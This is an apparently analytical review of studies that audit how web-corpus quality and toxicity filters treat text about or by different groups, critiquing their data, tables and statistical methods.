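The people in Wikidata are a poor sample of their groups. They are famous and disproportionately male and Western, as Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge. Nurses, cleaners and schoolchildren rarely have an entry. A filter could treat news about nurses quite differently from news about actresses, and this method would measure only how it treats news about actresses.

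Mentions are also spread very unequally among people. In a sample with 5,292 mentions of post-colonial women, a single head of state or pop star could account for hundreds, and a scandal involving one of them could shift the group's removal rate. Stranisci and Hardmeier found nearly the same mix of groups in all five samples, so the mix is stable within one month's crawl, but a group's removal rate could still depend on a few names. An auditor could check this by recalculating the rate with each person counted once, or by resampling people as well as websites.

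Linking names to records introduces further errors. If a parish newsletter thanks a local man named Michael Jackson, matching by title will count him as the singer. People mentioned only by pronoun or job title are not counted. The paper is also unclear about which spaCy model it used to find names. The text refers to the largest model, but the footnote gives the name of the small one, which would probably miss more names. Missed names skew the comparison if the program misses them more often in one group than another, for example because it learned mostly from English-language names.

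### The June 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues combined both approaches. They took 102,727 documents from the same crawl, linked names to Wikidata and searched for gender terms and words such as "Mexican". They ran four filters, three of which the earlier benchmark had used. The fourth was HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table shows the percentage of each group's sentences that each filter flagged. The last column, which is not in the paper, adds the four rates.

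| Sentences that mention | Hatebase | C4's word list | Dolma's classifier | HateBERT | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 0.1 | 77.3 |
| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 100.9 |
| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 0.1 | 76.9 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 93.1 |
| Central America | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 108.0 |
| Eastern Asia | 3.0 | 82.2 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 116.2 |
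| Western Europe | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 90.5 |
| Western Asia | 15.8 | 34.6 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 80.5 |

C4's list produces nearly all of the gaps between the gender groups. It flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. Dolma's classifier flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences about transgender people than of those about cisgender people.

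These rates must include some sentences that none of the four filters flagged, although according to the paper they cover only sentences with at least one flag. If every sentence in a group had a flag, the group's four rates would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77.3%, so at least 22.7% of those sentences have no flag. The sums for men, women, Western Europe and Western Asia are also below 100%.

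The rates can't be percentages of all sentences either. In the earlier benchmark, which used the same crawl and word list, C4's filter removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions of named people. Rates of 47% to 99% are only possible in a collection made up mostly of flagged sentences. Perhaps the team used one threshold for Dolma's classifier to assemble the collection and a stricter one to calculate the rates, or some unflagged sentences got into the groups by accident. The paper also reports 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences, which add up to 329,869, but gives the size of the combined set as 308,308.

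This matters because the base may differ from group to group. The rates for transgender people add up to just over 100%, so the filters could have flagged every sentence in that group. Removing the unflagged sentences from the cisgender group would raise its rate for C4's list from 48.5% to at least 62.7% (48.5 ÷ 0.773). The gap of 28 percentage points would then shrink to about 14 if the filters rarely flagged the same cisgender sentence, and could shrink further if they often did. The earlier benchmark supports the higher rate for women but offers no support for the result for transgender people. In Dodge and colleagues' ranking, the pattern for "trans" and "transgender" ranked below both "male" and "female".

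It is also unclear what counts as a mention of a cisgender person. Few writers use the word "cisgender", yet the team kept 47,031 sentences that mention either transgender or cisgender people. On all four filters, the rates for cisgender people are within about a percentage point of the rates for men. Most of the "cisgender" sentences may therefore mention someone who is simply not identified as transgender. If so, the audit compares sentences that are often about gender identity with sentences about any topic.

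The earlier benchmark suggests another reason why Hatebase flagged fewer of the sentences about transgender people. If "married to" was a frequent match here too, Hatebase would flag many ordinary biographies, which may be more common among the sentences about cisgender people.

### The 99.3% for Central America

The highest rate in the audit is for Central America, where C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences. The paper doesn't report group sizes, only that each region it analysed had at least 50 sentences, and even a rate this high would be weak evidence if it came from only 50.

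The Central America group must have far more than 50 sentences, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of it. One flagged sentence in 50 would be 2%, and a rate that rounds to 0.2% requires at least 400 sentences. The audit also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen the prompts and answers of deployed chatbots. A group of 458 sentences is the smallest that reproduces all seven published percentages for Central America. Other regions have much smaller groups, and the same calculation gives 63 sentences for Eastern Europe.

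A shortage of sentences therefore doesn't explain the 99.3%, but repeated advertisements from a few websites could. Two of the guardrails also flagged more than 95% of the sentences, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Ordinary writing about a region of many countries should be too varied to be flagged at rates above 95%. Sexual advertisements would fit those rates better, especially since the team used the United Nations' classification, which places Mexico in Central America, and "Mexican" is a plausible search term for pornography.

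Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues argue that flagging on this scale could lead to geographical bias in what models write. They would need to know the share of all mentions of the region that the filters remove to support that claim, and the audit doesn't provide it.

### What two annotators would keep

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues also asked two linguistics students, a man and a woman on an internship, to judge 500 of the sentences. For each one, the students decided whether to remove it and could describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and a student objected that removing it would deprive people with warts of useful health information. The students chose to keep 76 sentences because these gave practical information of this kind.

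The filters also missed text that the students wanted to remove. All four filters let through an advertisement for sexual webcam shows that one student considered degrading to sex workers.

The 88.5% probably overstates the share of the filters' removals that people would reverse. The team deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be borderline. Suppose people would keep 92% of such sentences but only 60% of those that both the filters and guardrails flag. If disagreements make up 90% of the sample, people would keep about 89% of it. If disagreements make up only half of the flagged text in the crawl, people would keep 76% of that text.

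The students were also lenient in general. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If both were equally strict, each would have removed about 17% of the sentences, and they would have agreed on removing only about 9%. Judging the filters therefore requires the keep rate for unflagged sentences, which the paper doesn't report. If that rate were also about 88%, the filters' flags would have had no relation to what the students found harmful, whereas a rate of 99% would make the flags a crude but real guide.

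The students also judged single sentences, while C4's builders removed whole pages. The students might want to delete the page a harmless sentence came from, or keep a page that contains an unpleasant one, such as a court report. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues present the exercise as a first pass and note that two annotators can't represent the range of views on what is harmful.

### Mentions and authors

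Stranisci and Hardmeier write that filters increase the underrepresentation of women, but their evidence covers text about women, not text by women. The difference between the two could be especially large for "lesbian", the term with the strongest link to removal in C4. Most of the removed pages that Dodge and colleagues read for this term were sexual or offensive. Much pornography labeled "lesbian" is probably neither by lesbians nor for them, so removing it may take very little of their writing out of the corpus.

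## Matching text to places

Counting mentions of a group measures text about that group. To measure text written by its members, an auditor can find out where each text comes from and attach that area's statistics, such as home values or the share of adults with degrees. This can go wrong if the place isn't the author's or if the area's statistics don't describe the author.

### Where the server is

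Every website has a numerical internet address, and databases list a country for each one. Dodge and colleagues used such a database to locate 175,000 random pages from the finished C4, and 51.3% were in the United States. By the researchers' ranking, India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have the largest English-speaking populations after the US. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US (about 3,050), Pakistan 0.06% (about 54), Nigeria 0.03% (about 27) and the Philippines 0.1% (about 90).

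A web page's server is often in a different country from its author, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge. The head of Nigeria's internet exchange, quoted in Nairametrics' *IXPN* (2026), says that about 80% of websites with Nigeria's .ng domain are on foreign servers. The *2023 Africa Domain Name Industry Study* (2023) by ICANN, which coordinates domain names, found that 53% of 4.1 million working African websites were hosted overseas. In 39 of the 54 African countries, more than 95% of sites on .org and a few similar domains were hosted overseas. American sites have less reason to use foreign servers. The Internet Society measured 12 countries and found that the US had the highest share of popular web content served from inside the country, at 83%.

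Large hosting companies make the location even harder to interpret. In *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web*, Akiwate, Habib and colleagues (2024) studied the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries and found that a single provider served 60% of the sites on Thailand's list. Some providers keep copies of a site around the world and answer each visitor from a nearby one, so an auditor who looks up a Thai site from Seattle may reach a server in the US. In IPinfo's *A look at 20 country-code TLDs, 80 million domains*, an Indian site on Amazon's servers in Mumbai counts as US-hosted, apparently because Amazon is a US company.

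Foreign hosting probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. If 80% of the Nigerian pages in C4 were on foreign servers, the 27 pages counted would imply a total of about 135, or 0.15% of the US count. At 95%, the total would be 540, or 0.6%. But neither estimate includes Nigerians who write on American platforms such as Reddit, because a server lookup can't distinguish them from Americans.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used clues in web addresses to assign a region to about a quarter of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. In samples from the three main confidence tiers, the region matched the server's country only 17% to 22% of the time. The largest combination of language and region was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because most American sites use addresses such as .com that don't indicate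 a country. An Egyptian recipe in Arabic can be on a French server under a .com address, so a mismatch doesn't mean that either method is simply wrong. But neither method locates the author, and Al Ghussin and colleagues warn against using their regions as demographic labels.

The server figures for C4 also cover only the finished corpus, so they can't show whether Nigeria has so few pages because Nigerians publish few, because Common Crawl collected few, or because the filters removed many. Locating the servers of pages in the unfiltered crawl would give a removal rate, but only for pages on Nigerian servers, which may come mostly from banks, universities and government offices. The regional flag rates from Stranisci and colleagues can't provide a removal rate for Nigerian writers either, because they cover text that mentions a place, regardless of who wrote it.

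### Articles from 1,410 school newspapers

An auditor can avoid server lookups by starting with publications whose location is known. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) did this with US high school newspapers. They collected 1.95 million articles from 2,483 schools whose newspaper sites used the same template. They then excluded schools other than high schools, articles from outside 2010 to 2019, photo and video pages, and schools with fewer than 100 articles. That left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools in 1,329 ZIP codes.

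The median home value and the percentage of adults with at least a bachelor's degree came from census data for each ZIP code. The percentage of people in rural areas and the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote were county figures. Data on the school itself, including its size and racial composition, came from a federal education database.

Gururangan and colleagues did not have access to OpenAI's quality classifier for GPT-3, so they rebuilt it from the published description. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word and two-word phrase in a text and converts the total into a probability. They trained it to distinguish 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl text, and it classified 91.7% of unseen text correctly. An article's score is the probability that it belongs with the Wikipedia,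 books and Reddit-linked pages. A question-and-answer piece with a graduating student scored 0.001, and a report on Nike's advertising campaign with the footballer Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

The researchers averaged the scores for each school and correlated the averages with the area statistics. The correlation was 0.27 with home values, 0.30 with degrees, −0.30 with rurality and −0.33 with the Republican vote. Newspapers in richer, more educated, more urban and more Democratic places tended to score higher, but each statistic alone accounts for only 7% to 11% of the variation in schools' average scores.

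### What the regressions found

Rich places also tend to be educated and urban, so Gururangan and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each statistic with the others held constant. The regression covered 968 schools. They left out schools that had no match in the federal database or no figure for size, and schools in ZIP codes with median home values of $1 million or more, the value at which the census figures stop.

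The table shows results from the paper's main model and two alternatives in its appendix, converted to points on a 0-to-100 scale. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Change | Main model | With racial composition | With vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| County 10 percentage points more rural | −0.7* | −0.7* | −0.2 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with degrees | +0.6* | +0.5* | +0.7* |
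| Home values twice as high | +1.0* | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6* | +0.5* | +0.6* |
| Public rather than private school | +1.5* | +2.0* | +1.7* |
| 10 percentage points more Asian students | | +0.8* | |
| 10 percentage points more mixed-race students | | +0.5 | |
| 10 percentage points more Black students | | −0.1 | |
| 10 percentage points more Hispanic students | | −0.2 | |
| 10 percentage points more Republican votes | | | −1.1* |
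| R-squared | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.164 |

The individual effects are small, but they add up when several go in the same direction. For example, the main model predicts a gap of about 13 points between two public schools. One has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. The other has 250 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000.

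An R-squared of 0.14 means the model accounts for 14% of the variation in schools' average scores. Gururangan and colleagues consider any such share notable because the classifier's only input is an article's text. That is reasonable, but an auditor still couldn't predict a school's score well from its location. The model would account for even less of the variation between single articles, since articles from the same school also differ.

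The alternative models weaken the finding about wealth, because home values are significant only in the main model. Degrees, school size and public status are significant in all three. Rurality stops being significant once vote share is included. Gururangan and colleagues point out that rural areas vote heavily Republican, so the regression can't easily separate the two, and they consider wealth and geography more plausible causes than parents' politics. Places that are wealthy, educated and urban score higher, but the data can't reliably show how much each trait contributes.

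The evidence on rurality and vote share is also weaker than the sample of 968 schools implies, because both are measured by county and the schools are in only 354 counties. Schools in the same county share the same values, and the paper describes no adjustment for this, so its tests may overstate the statistical significance of the results.

### Racial composition

In the model with racial composition, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect. The estimates are also small. A school where half the students are Black scores about half a point lower than an otherwise similar school with no Black students.

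This doesn't establish that the classifier scores Black and white students' writing equally. The regression compares schools in equally wealthy, educated and urban places, but US schools are segregated, and Black students may more often attend schools in poorer areas. If so, the classifier could give their articles lower scores on average, and the regression would attribute the difference to home values or degrees. An audit of removal rates has to measure the whole difference, whatever its cause. Gururangan and colleagues don't report the simple correlation between racial composition and scores, which would have been more useful for this purpose. Their tables also omit standard errors, so readers can't tell how large an effect might have gone undetected.

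The positive result for Asian students is also hard to interpret. Schools with more Asian students tend to be in areas with higher home values (a correlation of 0.32), so the result may partly reflect wealth.

### One genre, many topics

All the texts in this study are articles from student newspapers that use the same website template, and nearly all the writers are teenagers. Using a single genre makes the comparison much stronger than one between tweets and interviews, for example. The classifier scored school articles below professional news, so comparing student articles from poor areas with news sites from rich ones would mostly have measured the difference between amateurs and professionals. That difference can't explain the gap in scores here, because the study includes only student articles.

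Topic and length still vary. Gururangan and colleagues ran a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces and found that those entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while those about sport scored 25 points higher. First- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

The regression on schools didn't include topic or length, either of which could explain much of its result. If articles were 8% longer in places where homes cost twice as much, length alone would account for the 1-point effect of home values (log₂ 1.08 × 8.8 ≈ 1.0). Schools in wealthy areas may also publish more about national politics and less about school events. In either case, a filter would still disadvantage the poorer schools' articles, but because of their topic or length rather than the variety of English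 the students use.

Another possible explanation is that students in wealthier areas write better and the classifier detects this. To test whether the classifier measures writing skill, Gururangan and colleagues ran it on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Its scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements oversell products scored 67 points higher than essays on the baseline question. The classifier also scored news from unreliable outlets about as highly as news from reliable ones. Better writing could still explain some of the gap between schools, but a high score is poor evidence of good writing.

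### An area's average and its writers

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the filter favours text by writers from wealthy, educated and urban backgrounds. Their data describe the writers' surroundings, so this conclusion risks the ecological fallacy, which is inferring facts about individuals from figures for an area.

Suppose a filter removes 25 of 100 articles from one area and 15 of 100 from another. Students from poor families wrote 30 of the articles in the first area and 10 in the second. These totals don't show whether the filter is harder on poor students. It could be removing a larger share of their articles than of everyone else's, or a smaller share.

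| | Removed in first area | Removed in second area | Overall removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: poor students | 15 of 30 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Case 1: other students | 10 of 70 | 10 of 90 | 12.5% |
| Case 2: poor students | 3 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Case 2: other students | 22 of 70 | 14 of 90 | 22.5% |

In the second case, the filter removes poor students' articles less than half as often as other students'. The poorer area loses more articles for some other reason, perhaps because its school has no journalism teacher. An auditor with only the area totals can't tell which case is true.

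Real area statistics describe the writers less closely than the figures in this example, which assumes that the auditor knows how many articles poor students wrote. A school may draw pupils from several ZIP codes, and a ZIP code may contain both a well-funded school and a struggling one. The students who write for the newspaper may also be better off than their classmates. Gururangan and colleagues call the degree figure "parental education", but it covers all adults over 25 in the ZIP code, including those with no child at the school. The school's racial composition is a closer match, but it still describes the whole student body rather than the newspaper's staff. The dialect model also starts from census figures, but it adjusts them using the words in each text.

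Claims about the areas themselves avoid the fallacy. The study is good evidence that this classifier gives school newspapers from rural counties lower scores on average. An auditor concerned about losing rural newspapers doesn't need to know who wrote each article.

The study also measured average scores, not removal rates, so the number of articles a school would lose because of a 13-point gap depends on how the corpus builder uses the scores.

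### Schools outside the sample

The sample includes only schools whose newspaper has a website that uses this template and at least 100 articles. Gururangan and colleagues note that it probably misses both the poorest schools, which may lack good internet access, and the richest, which may have their own publishing platforms. The regression also leaves out 442 of the 1,410 schools, including those in the most expensive ZIP codes.

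The researchers speculate that a wider collection would show the same trends. This seems likely for schools in poor areas. A school there that has published 100 newspaper articles online is probably better organised than its neighbours, so the sample may understate the gap. But schools with no newspaper contribute no articles to a crawl for a filter to remove.

The study also provides little evidence about adults or other kinds of writing. Teachers edit some of the articles, which probably removes dialect and slang before the classifier scores them. Forum posts by adults in the same ZIP codes could show a wider gap, or one with different causes.

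### Newer quality classifiers

This study remains a standard reference. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites it for the claim that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. But many recent corpora use educational classifiers like FineWeb-Edu's instead, and there seems to be no published test of these classifiers on the school newspapers.

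There are reasons to expect some gap between places. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, whose rewriting test showed that the FineWeb-Edu classifier favours Wikipedia's style, also sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas and found that it strongly favours some of them, with science among the highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that a quality classifier could learn text length from its training examples, though its builders did not intend to measure length. Topic, style and length all affected the older classifier's scores for school articles, so if they differ between rich and poor areas, the scores could differ too.

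The direction of the gap is less certain, because the GPT-3 classifier gave high scores to opinion pieces about elections and sport, which an educational classifier may not score highly. If newspapers in wealthy areas publish more about politics and those in rural areas publish more about farming or science projects, the gap could shrink or reverse.

Repeating the study with the FineWeb-Edu classifier would settle this for school newspapers. The classifier is free to download, but Gururangan and colleagues released only each school's average score and statistics, partly because the writers were minors. An outside auditor would have to collect the articles again.

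## Using what authors say about themselves

Area statistics describe a writer's neighbours as well as the writer. Many website owners describe themselves, usually on an "About me" or "About us" page, and an auditor can use that description to label the rest of the site. *AboutMe* did this for 10.3 million websites and ran ten filters on one page from each. This comes closer than the other audits to measuring how much of a group's text a filter removes, although the groups are mostly occupations and countries.

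### From an "about" page to a label

The team searched 24 Common Crawl releases from 2020 to 2023 for web addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". They dropped sites with several candidate pages because they couldn't tell which one described the owner. From each remaining site they took the "about" page and one other page chosen at random. They took the labels from the "about" page and ran the filters on the other page, so the self-description couldn't affect the filters' results.

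Suppose an "about" page reads "I'm a nurse and a mother of two in Leeds. My husband is a plumber." The team's programs should label the site as belonging to an individual, with the roles "nurse" and "mother" and the country United Kingdom, and should ignore "plumber". If a filter removes the site's post about packed lunches, that counts as a removal for nurses, mothers and the UK.

| Label | How the team assigned it | Coverage | Accuracy |
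|---|---|---|---|
| Individual or organisation | Web address or, if unclear, a classifier that uses pronouns and personal names | All sites | F1 of 0.892 |
| Social role | A small language model that tags words in the "about" text | 77.7% of individuals' sites | F1 of 0.898 |
| Country | The country that the "about" page refers to most | 63.2% of sites | 79.46% of labelled sites belong to the country |
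| Topic | One of 50 clusters of "about" pages with similar vocabulary | All sites | Not measured |

F1 combines precision and recall in one score. For roles, recall was 0.945 and precision was 0.856, so about one in seven tagged words was not a role of the site's owner. The team measured both on only 200 sentences.

The country label is the least accurate. The team read 200 "about" pages and found that the label was right about the owner 79.46% of the time. That figure fits 89 correct labels out of 112, which gives a 95% interval of about 71% to 86%. Using the first country mentioned instead of the most frequent one would have lowered it to 65.2%. The team also reports an accuracy of 91.0%, but that measures how often the page really mentions the assigned country. A British tour operator's page may mention Egypt more than Britain, and travel is the most common topic among the sites labelled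 as North African.

The advantage of this method is coverage. Country domains such as .uk would have placed only 10.38% of the sites.

Because each site supplies one page, the results don't depend on a few huge sites whose pages all pass or fail together. But a blog with ten pages counts as much as a shop with 10,000, so the removal rates describe sites better than they describe the documents in a crawl. People who write on forums or social media don't appear unless they also have their own site.

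### Topics and occupations

The ten filters were four classifiers that compare a page with chosen examples of good text, a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia, a set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, and four language identifiers. For most of them, the team used both the strict cutoff, which keeps the top tenth of pages, and the lenient cutoff, which removes the bottom tenth. Two identifiers, CLD2 and langdetect, gave so many pages the same score that the lenient cutoff removed 5.2% and 8.7% instead. The Gopher rules have their own fixed thresholds.

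The table lists the topics and roles with the highest and lowest figures for each of the four classifiers. If a classifier treated all topics alike, every topic's figure would be about 10%.

| Examples of good text | Kept most often by the strict cutoff | Removed most often by the lenient cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | News 27%; correspondents 38% | Homes 21%; home inspectors 33% |
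| Reddit-linked pages | News 32%; game developers 43% | Property 20%; home inspectors 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News 28%; correspondents 32% | Blogs 21%; quilters 25% |
| Wikipedia | Research 26%; laureates 35% | Cleaning and repair 22%; wedding planners 21% |

The occupations whose pages a classifier keeps closely match the topics it scores highly. A classifier that gives news high scores keeps journalists' pages, and one that gives property listings low scores removes estate agents' pages. The team also compared each role's pages with the subset that used more of that role's vocabulary. This subset scored even higher for roles that a classifier already favoured, but the same or lower for the lowest-scoring roles.

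The team concludes that some quality classifiers act like topic filters, and topic has the largest effect of the traits they measured. But topic, region, page length and type of owner together explain only 4% to 12% of the variation in the four classifiers' scores, so pages on the same topic can still get very different scores. Topic probably has a larger effect than measured, because the topic label describes the site's "about" page and the filter scored a different page, which may be on another topic (a plumber's site can contain a post about an election).

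The choice of training examples doesn't fully determine which text a filter scores highly. The perplexity filter and one of the classifiers were both trained on Wikipedia, but their average scores for the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity filter's topic scores had a correlation of 0.86 with those of the fastText language identifier. Both gave low scores to online shops, whose pages often consist of product names and specifications.

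The team also tested whether filters favour high-status work, using survey ratings of occupational prestige that were available for 462 roles. Roles with lower prestige had slightly lower average scores on all five model-based quality filters. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for 3% to 5% of the variation in average scores between roles. Salary mattered only for the perplexity filter and the Gopher rules, with correlations of 0.21. These results are good evidence that the filters slightly favour prestigious jobs. Because they compare average scores, they don't show how many pages a cleaner would lose compared with a lawyer. The prestige ratings are also American, while many of the sites aren't.

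### Individuals and organisations

The filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages. The team had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The strict fastText cutoff kept 8% of organisations' pages and 17% of individuals', which raised individuals' share of the collection from 25% to about 42%.

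Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' partly because shops and manufacturers dominate several low-scoring topics. But individuals also scored higher within most topics on every model-based filter except the classifier based on pages that Wikipedia cites. The classifier rebuilt from GPT-3's description scored them higher in 92% of topics. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and they contain fewer common words such as "the" and "that".

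A filter that favours formal sources such as Wikipedia doesn't necessarily remove amateurs' writing. Most of the organisations in this collection are nothing like newspapers or universities. An auditor who compared hobby blogs only with news sites could easily find that the filter removes the blogs at a higher rate.

### Pages from Asia

CLD2 removed pages from Eastern Asian sites 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern European ones. The absolute loss is modest because CLD2 removed only 5.2% of all pages. For example, if it removed 5% of the Northern European pages, it removed 12% of the Eastern Asian ones, and the retention ratio is 0.93 (88% divided by 95%).

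Topic explains some of this gap. In Eastern Asia, 29.2% of the sites belong to a cluster about equipment and production, and CLD2 removed 13% of the pages in that cluster. If the cluster were the only difference between the two regions, Eastern Asia's removal rate would be about 1.4 times Northern Europe's, well below the observed 2.4 times.

To separate the influences more carefully, the team used a regression for each model-based filter. It predicts a page's score from the page's length, the site's topic and continent, whether the site's owner is an individual, and whether the country is "core anglophone" (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand). The coefficients below are in standard deviations of the filter's score, and those for Asia and Europe are relative to Africa.

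| Filter | Asia | Europe | Core anglophone | Page twice as long | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | −0.152 | −0.004 | +0.112 | +0.206 | 0.175 |
| CLD2 | −0.164 | −0.050 | +0.098 | +0.015 | 0.009 |
| CLD3 | −0.174 | −0.002 | +0.069 | +0.125 | 0.061 |
| langdetect | −0.071 | −0.027 | +0.053 | +0.055 | 0.011 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | −0.102 | +0.063 | +0.002 | +0.132 | 0.078 |
| Classifier rebuilt from GPT-3's | +0.002 | +0.078 | −0.147 | +0.142 | 0.124 |

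The coefficient for a British page is the sum of the European and core anglophone coefficients. For fastText, that sum is +0.108, compared with −0.152 for a Chinese page on the same topic, a gap of 0.26 standard deviations. Cutting a page's length by almost 60% would lower its score by the same amount.

All four language identifiers therefore give Asian pages lower scores even when topic and length are the same. The quality classifier's coefficients instead predict a slightly higher score for an Asian page than for an American one, because the American page gets +0.090 for the Americas and −0.147 for being core anglophone.

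The regression predicts scores rather than removals, so it is weaker evidence about which groups a filter removes. For CLD2, its R-squared is also under 0.01, meaning it explains less than 1% of the variance in scores.

The regression also leaves out text in other languages, a likely cause of the remaining gap. Regions with lower English scores had more paragraphs that the identifiers classed as non-English (correlation about −0.79). The team read some of these paragraphs and found that some were misclassified English, often because of names of products, people or places. Others were in Chinese, Spanish or Polish, on pages that mix languages or repeat the same content in translation. These pages are a problem for any filter that must keep or remove the whole page, however well it recognises each language. The team doesn't report how much of the gap comes from misclassified English and how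 much from multilingual pages.

### The pages that had already failed

Before this, the team kept only pages that fastText scored above 0.5 for English, because its labelling tools work best in English. This step removed the pages most likely to fail a language filter, so the audit can't count them. The team acknowledges that the step probably excluded some real English.

The published gaps between regions are probably too small, because fastText's lenient cutoff removed only pages scoring between 0.5 and 0.68, and the worst cases scored below that range. An auditor could estimate the loss by having people read a sample of the pages that scored under 0.5 and count how many from each region are in English.

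### Race, gender and what people leave out

The team didn't label race or gender. Site owners state these less often than their job or location, and the team wanted to extract what people had said about themselves rather than infer it. Pronouns would have partly indicated gender, but the programs couldn't distinguish a singular "they" from a plural one. The team found only about 21 sites whose owners used newer pronouns such as "xe", too few to analyse.

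Some of the role labels reveal gender or religion. With the classifier trained on Wikipedia, the lenient cutoff removed 19% of the pages from sites whose owner uses the word "mama", compared with 8% of all individuals' pages. This doesn't measure a gap between women and men, because the published lists show only the roles at the extremes and give no figure for fathers. The difference could be between parenting blogs and other sites.

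The problem is clearer with religion. FastText's strict cutoff kept 32% of pages by people who call themselves Christian, 31% of those by Catholics and 28% of those by atheists, compared with 17% for individuals in general. People who mention their beliefs on an "about" page may tend to write long posts in ordinary prose, which the identifier easily recognises as English. That seems more likely than the identifier favouring both Christians and atheists. The Christian group also excludes Christians who don't mention their faith, such as those whose "about" page only describes their plumbing business.

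Reporting bias arises when people who disclose a trait differ from people who have it but don't say so. It can distort a removal rate even if every self-description is true. Suppose 1,000 Black writers each have one web page, and 100 of them mention their race, mostly because they write about racism. A filter removes 30 of those 100 pages and 90 of the other 900. The measured removal rate is 30%, but the true rate for Black writers is 12%. If the writers who mentioned their race were mainly professors with carefully edited pages, the measured rate could instead be too low.

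Reporting bias also affects the country labels. The program found no country for more than a third of the sites, and the regional comparisons exclude those sites.

### Self-reports on social media

Studies of Twitter profiles show how uneven disclosure can be. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, searched profile descriptions for words such as "black", "white", "Asian" and "Latina". Of the 2.5 million users who matched exactly one group, 53.8% matched the Black category. By comparison, 9.5% of the 3,572 Twitter users asked for their race in an earlier survey were Black.

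Many of the matches were false, since "black" also describes coffee and cats. Filters for colours, common phrases and quotations raised the precision from 76.7% to 86.8%. But the imbalance remained even when the researchers required a phrase such as "Black woman" or "Asian guy": 40.8% of the matched users were Black and 51.2% were white. If the survey sample is typical of Twitter, Black users were about seven times as likely as white users to state their race this way. White users who do state it are therefore unusual, which makes them a poor baseline for measuring a removal gap. Wood-Doughty and colleagues found many differences in how the labelled groups tweet, but couldn't tell whether these came from race or from the decision to mention it.

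The way people disclose the same fact can change the sample. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, compared users in ten US cities who attached GPS coordinates to their tweets with users who named the city in their profile. Judging by first names, the GPS users were about two years younger on average and slightly more often women. They also used local non-standard words about 50% more often. A filter that penalises such words would appear harsher on a city if the auditor located its residents by GPS rather than by profile.

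A stated location can also be out of date or far from where someone writes. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* (2019) compared 2.7 million users' profile locations with the places they tweeted from, and only 59% of the distances were under 100 miles. Such mismatches matter less for country labels, like those in *AboutMe*, than for city or neighbourhood labels.

To measure reporting bias directly, an auditor needs people whose traits are known from another source. *Building the Ipseome* (Jones, 2026) describes a public dataset that would allow this on a small scale. It contains self-descriptions by a representative sample of US adults, along with their age, sex and ethnicity. An auditor could count how many Black and white respondents mention their race, and check whether the ones who mention it write differently from the ones who don't. However, one wave had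 only 611 responses, which would include perhaps 75 Black respondents. The survey also asked people for twenty statements about themselves, so they probably disclosed more than they would on a business website.

### Repeating the audit with newer filters

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the *AboutMe* audit, although *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still cites it for the claim that quality filters exclude communities and topics.

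The closest newer evidence is about topic. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and product pages, and measured how two recent quality classifiers change the mix. To find out how much the mix itself matters, they built a corpus with the same proportions of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu's classifier would select, but picked the pages within each category at random. A model trained on this corpus got 84% of the improvement in test scores that the classifier produced. The same test with the classifier behind another corpus, DCLM, gave 35%.

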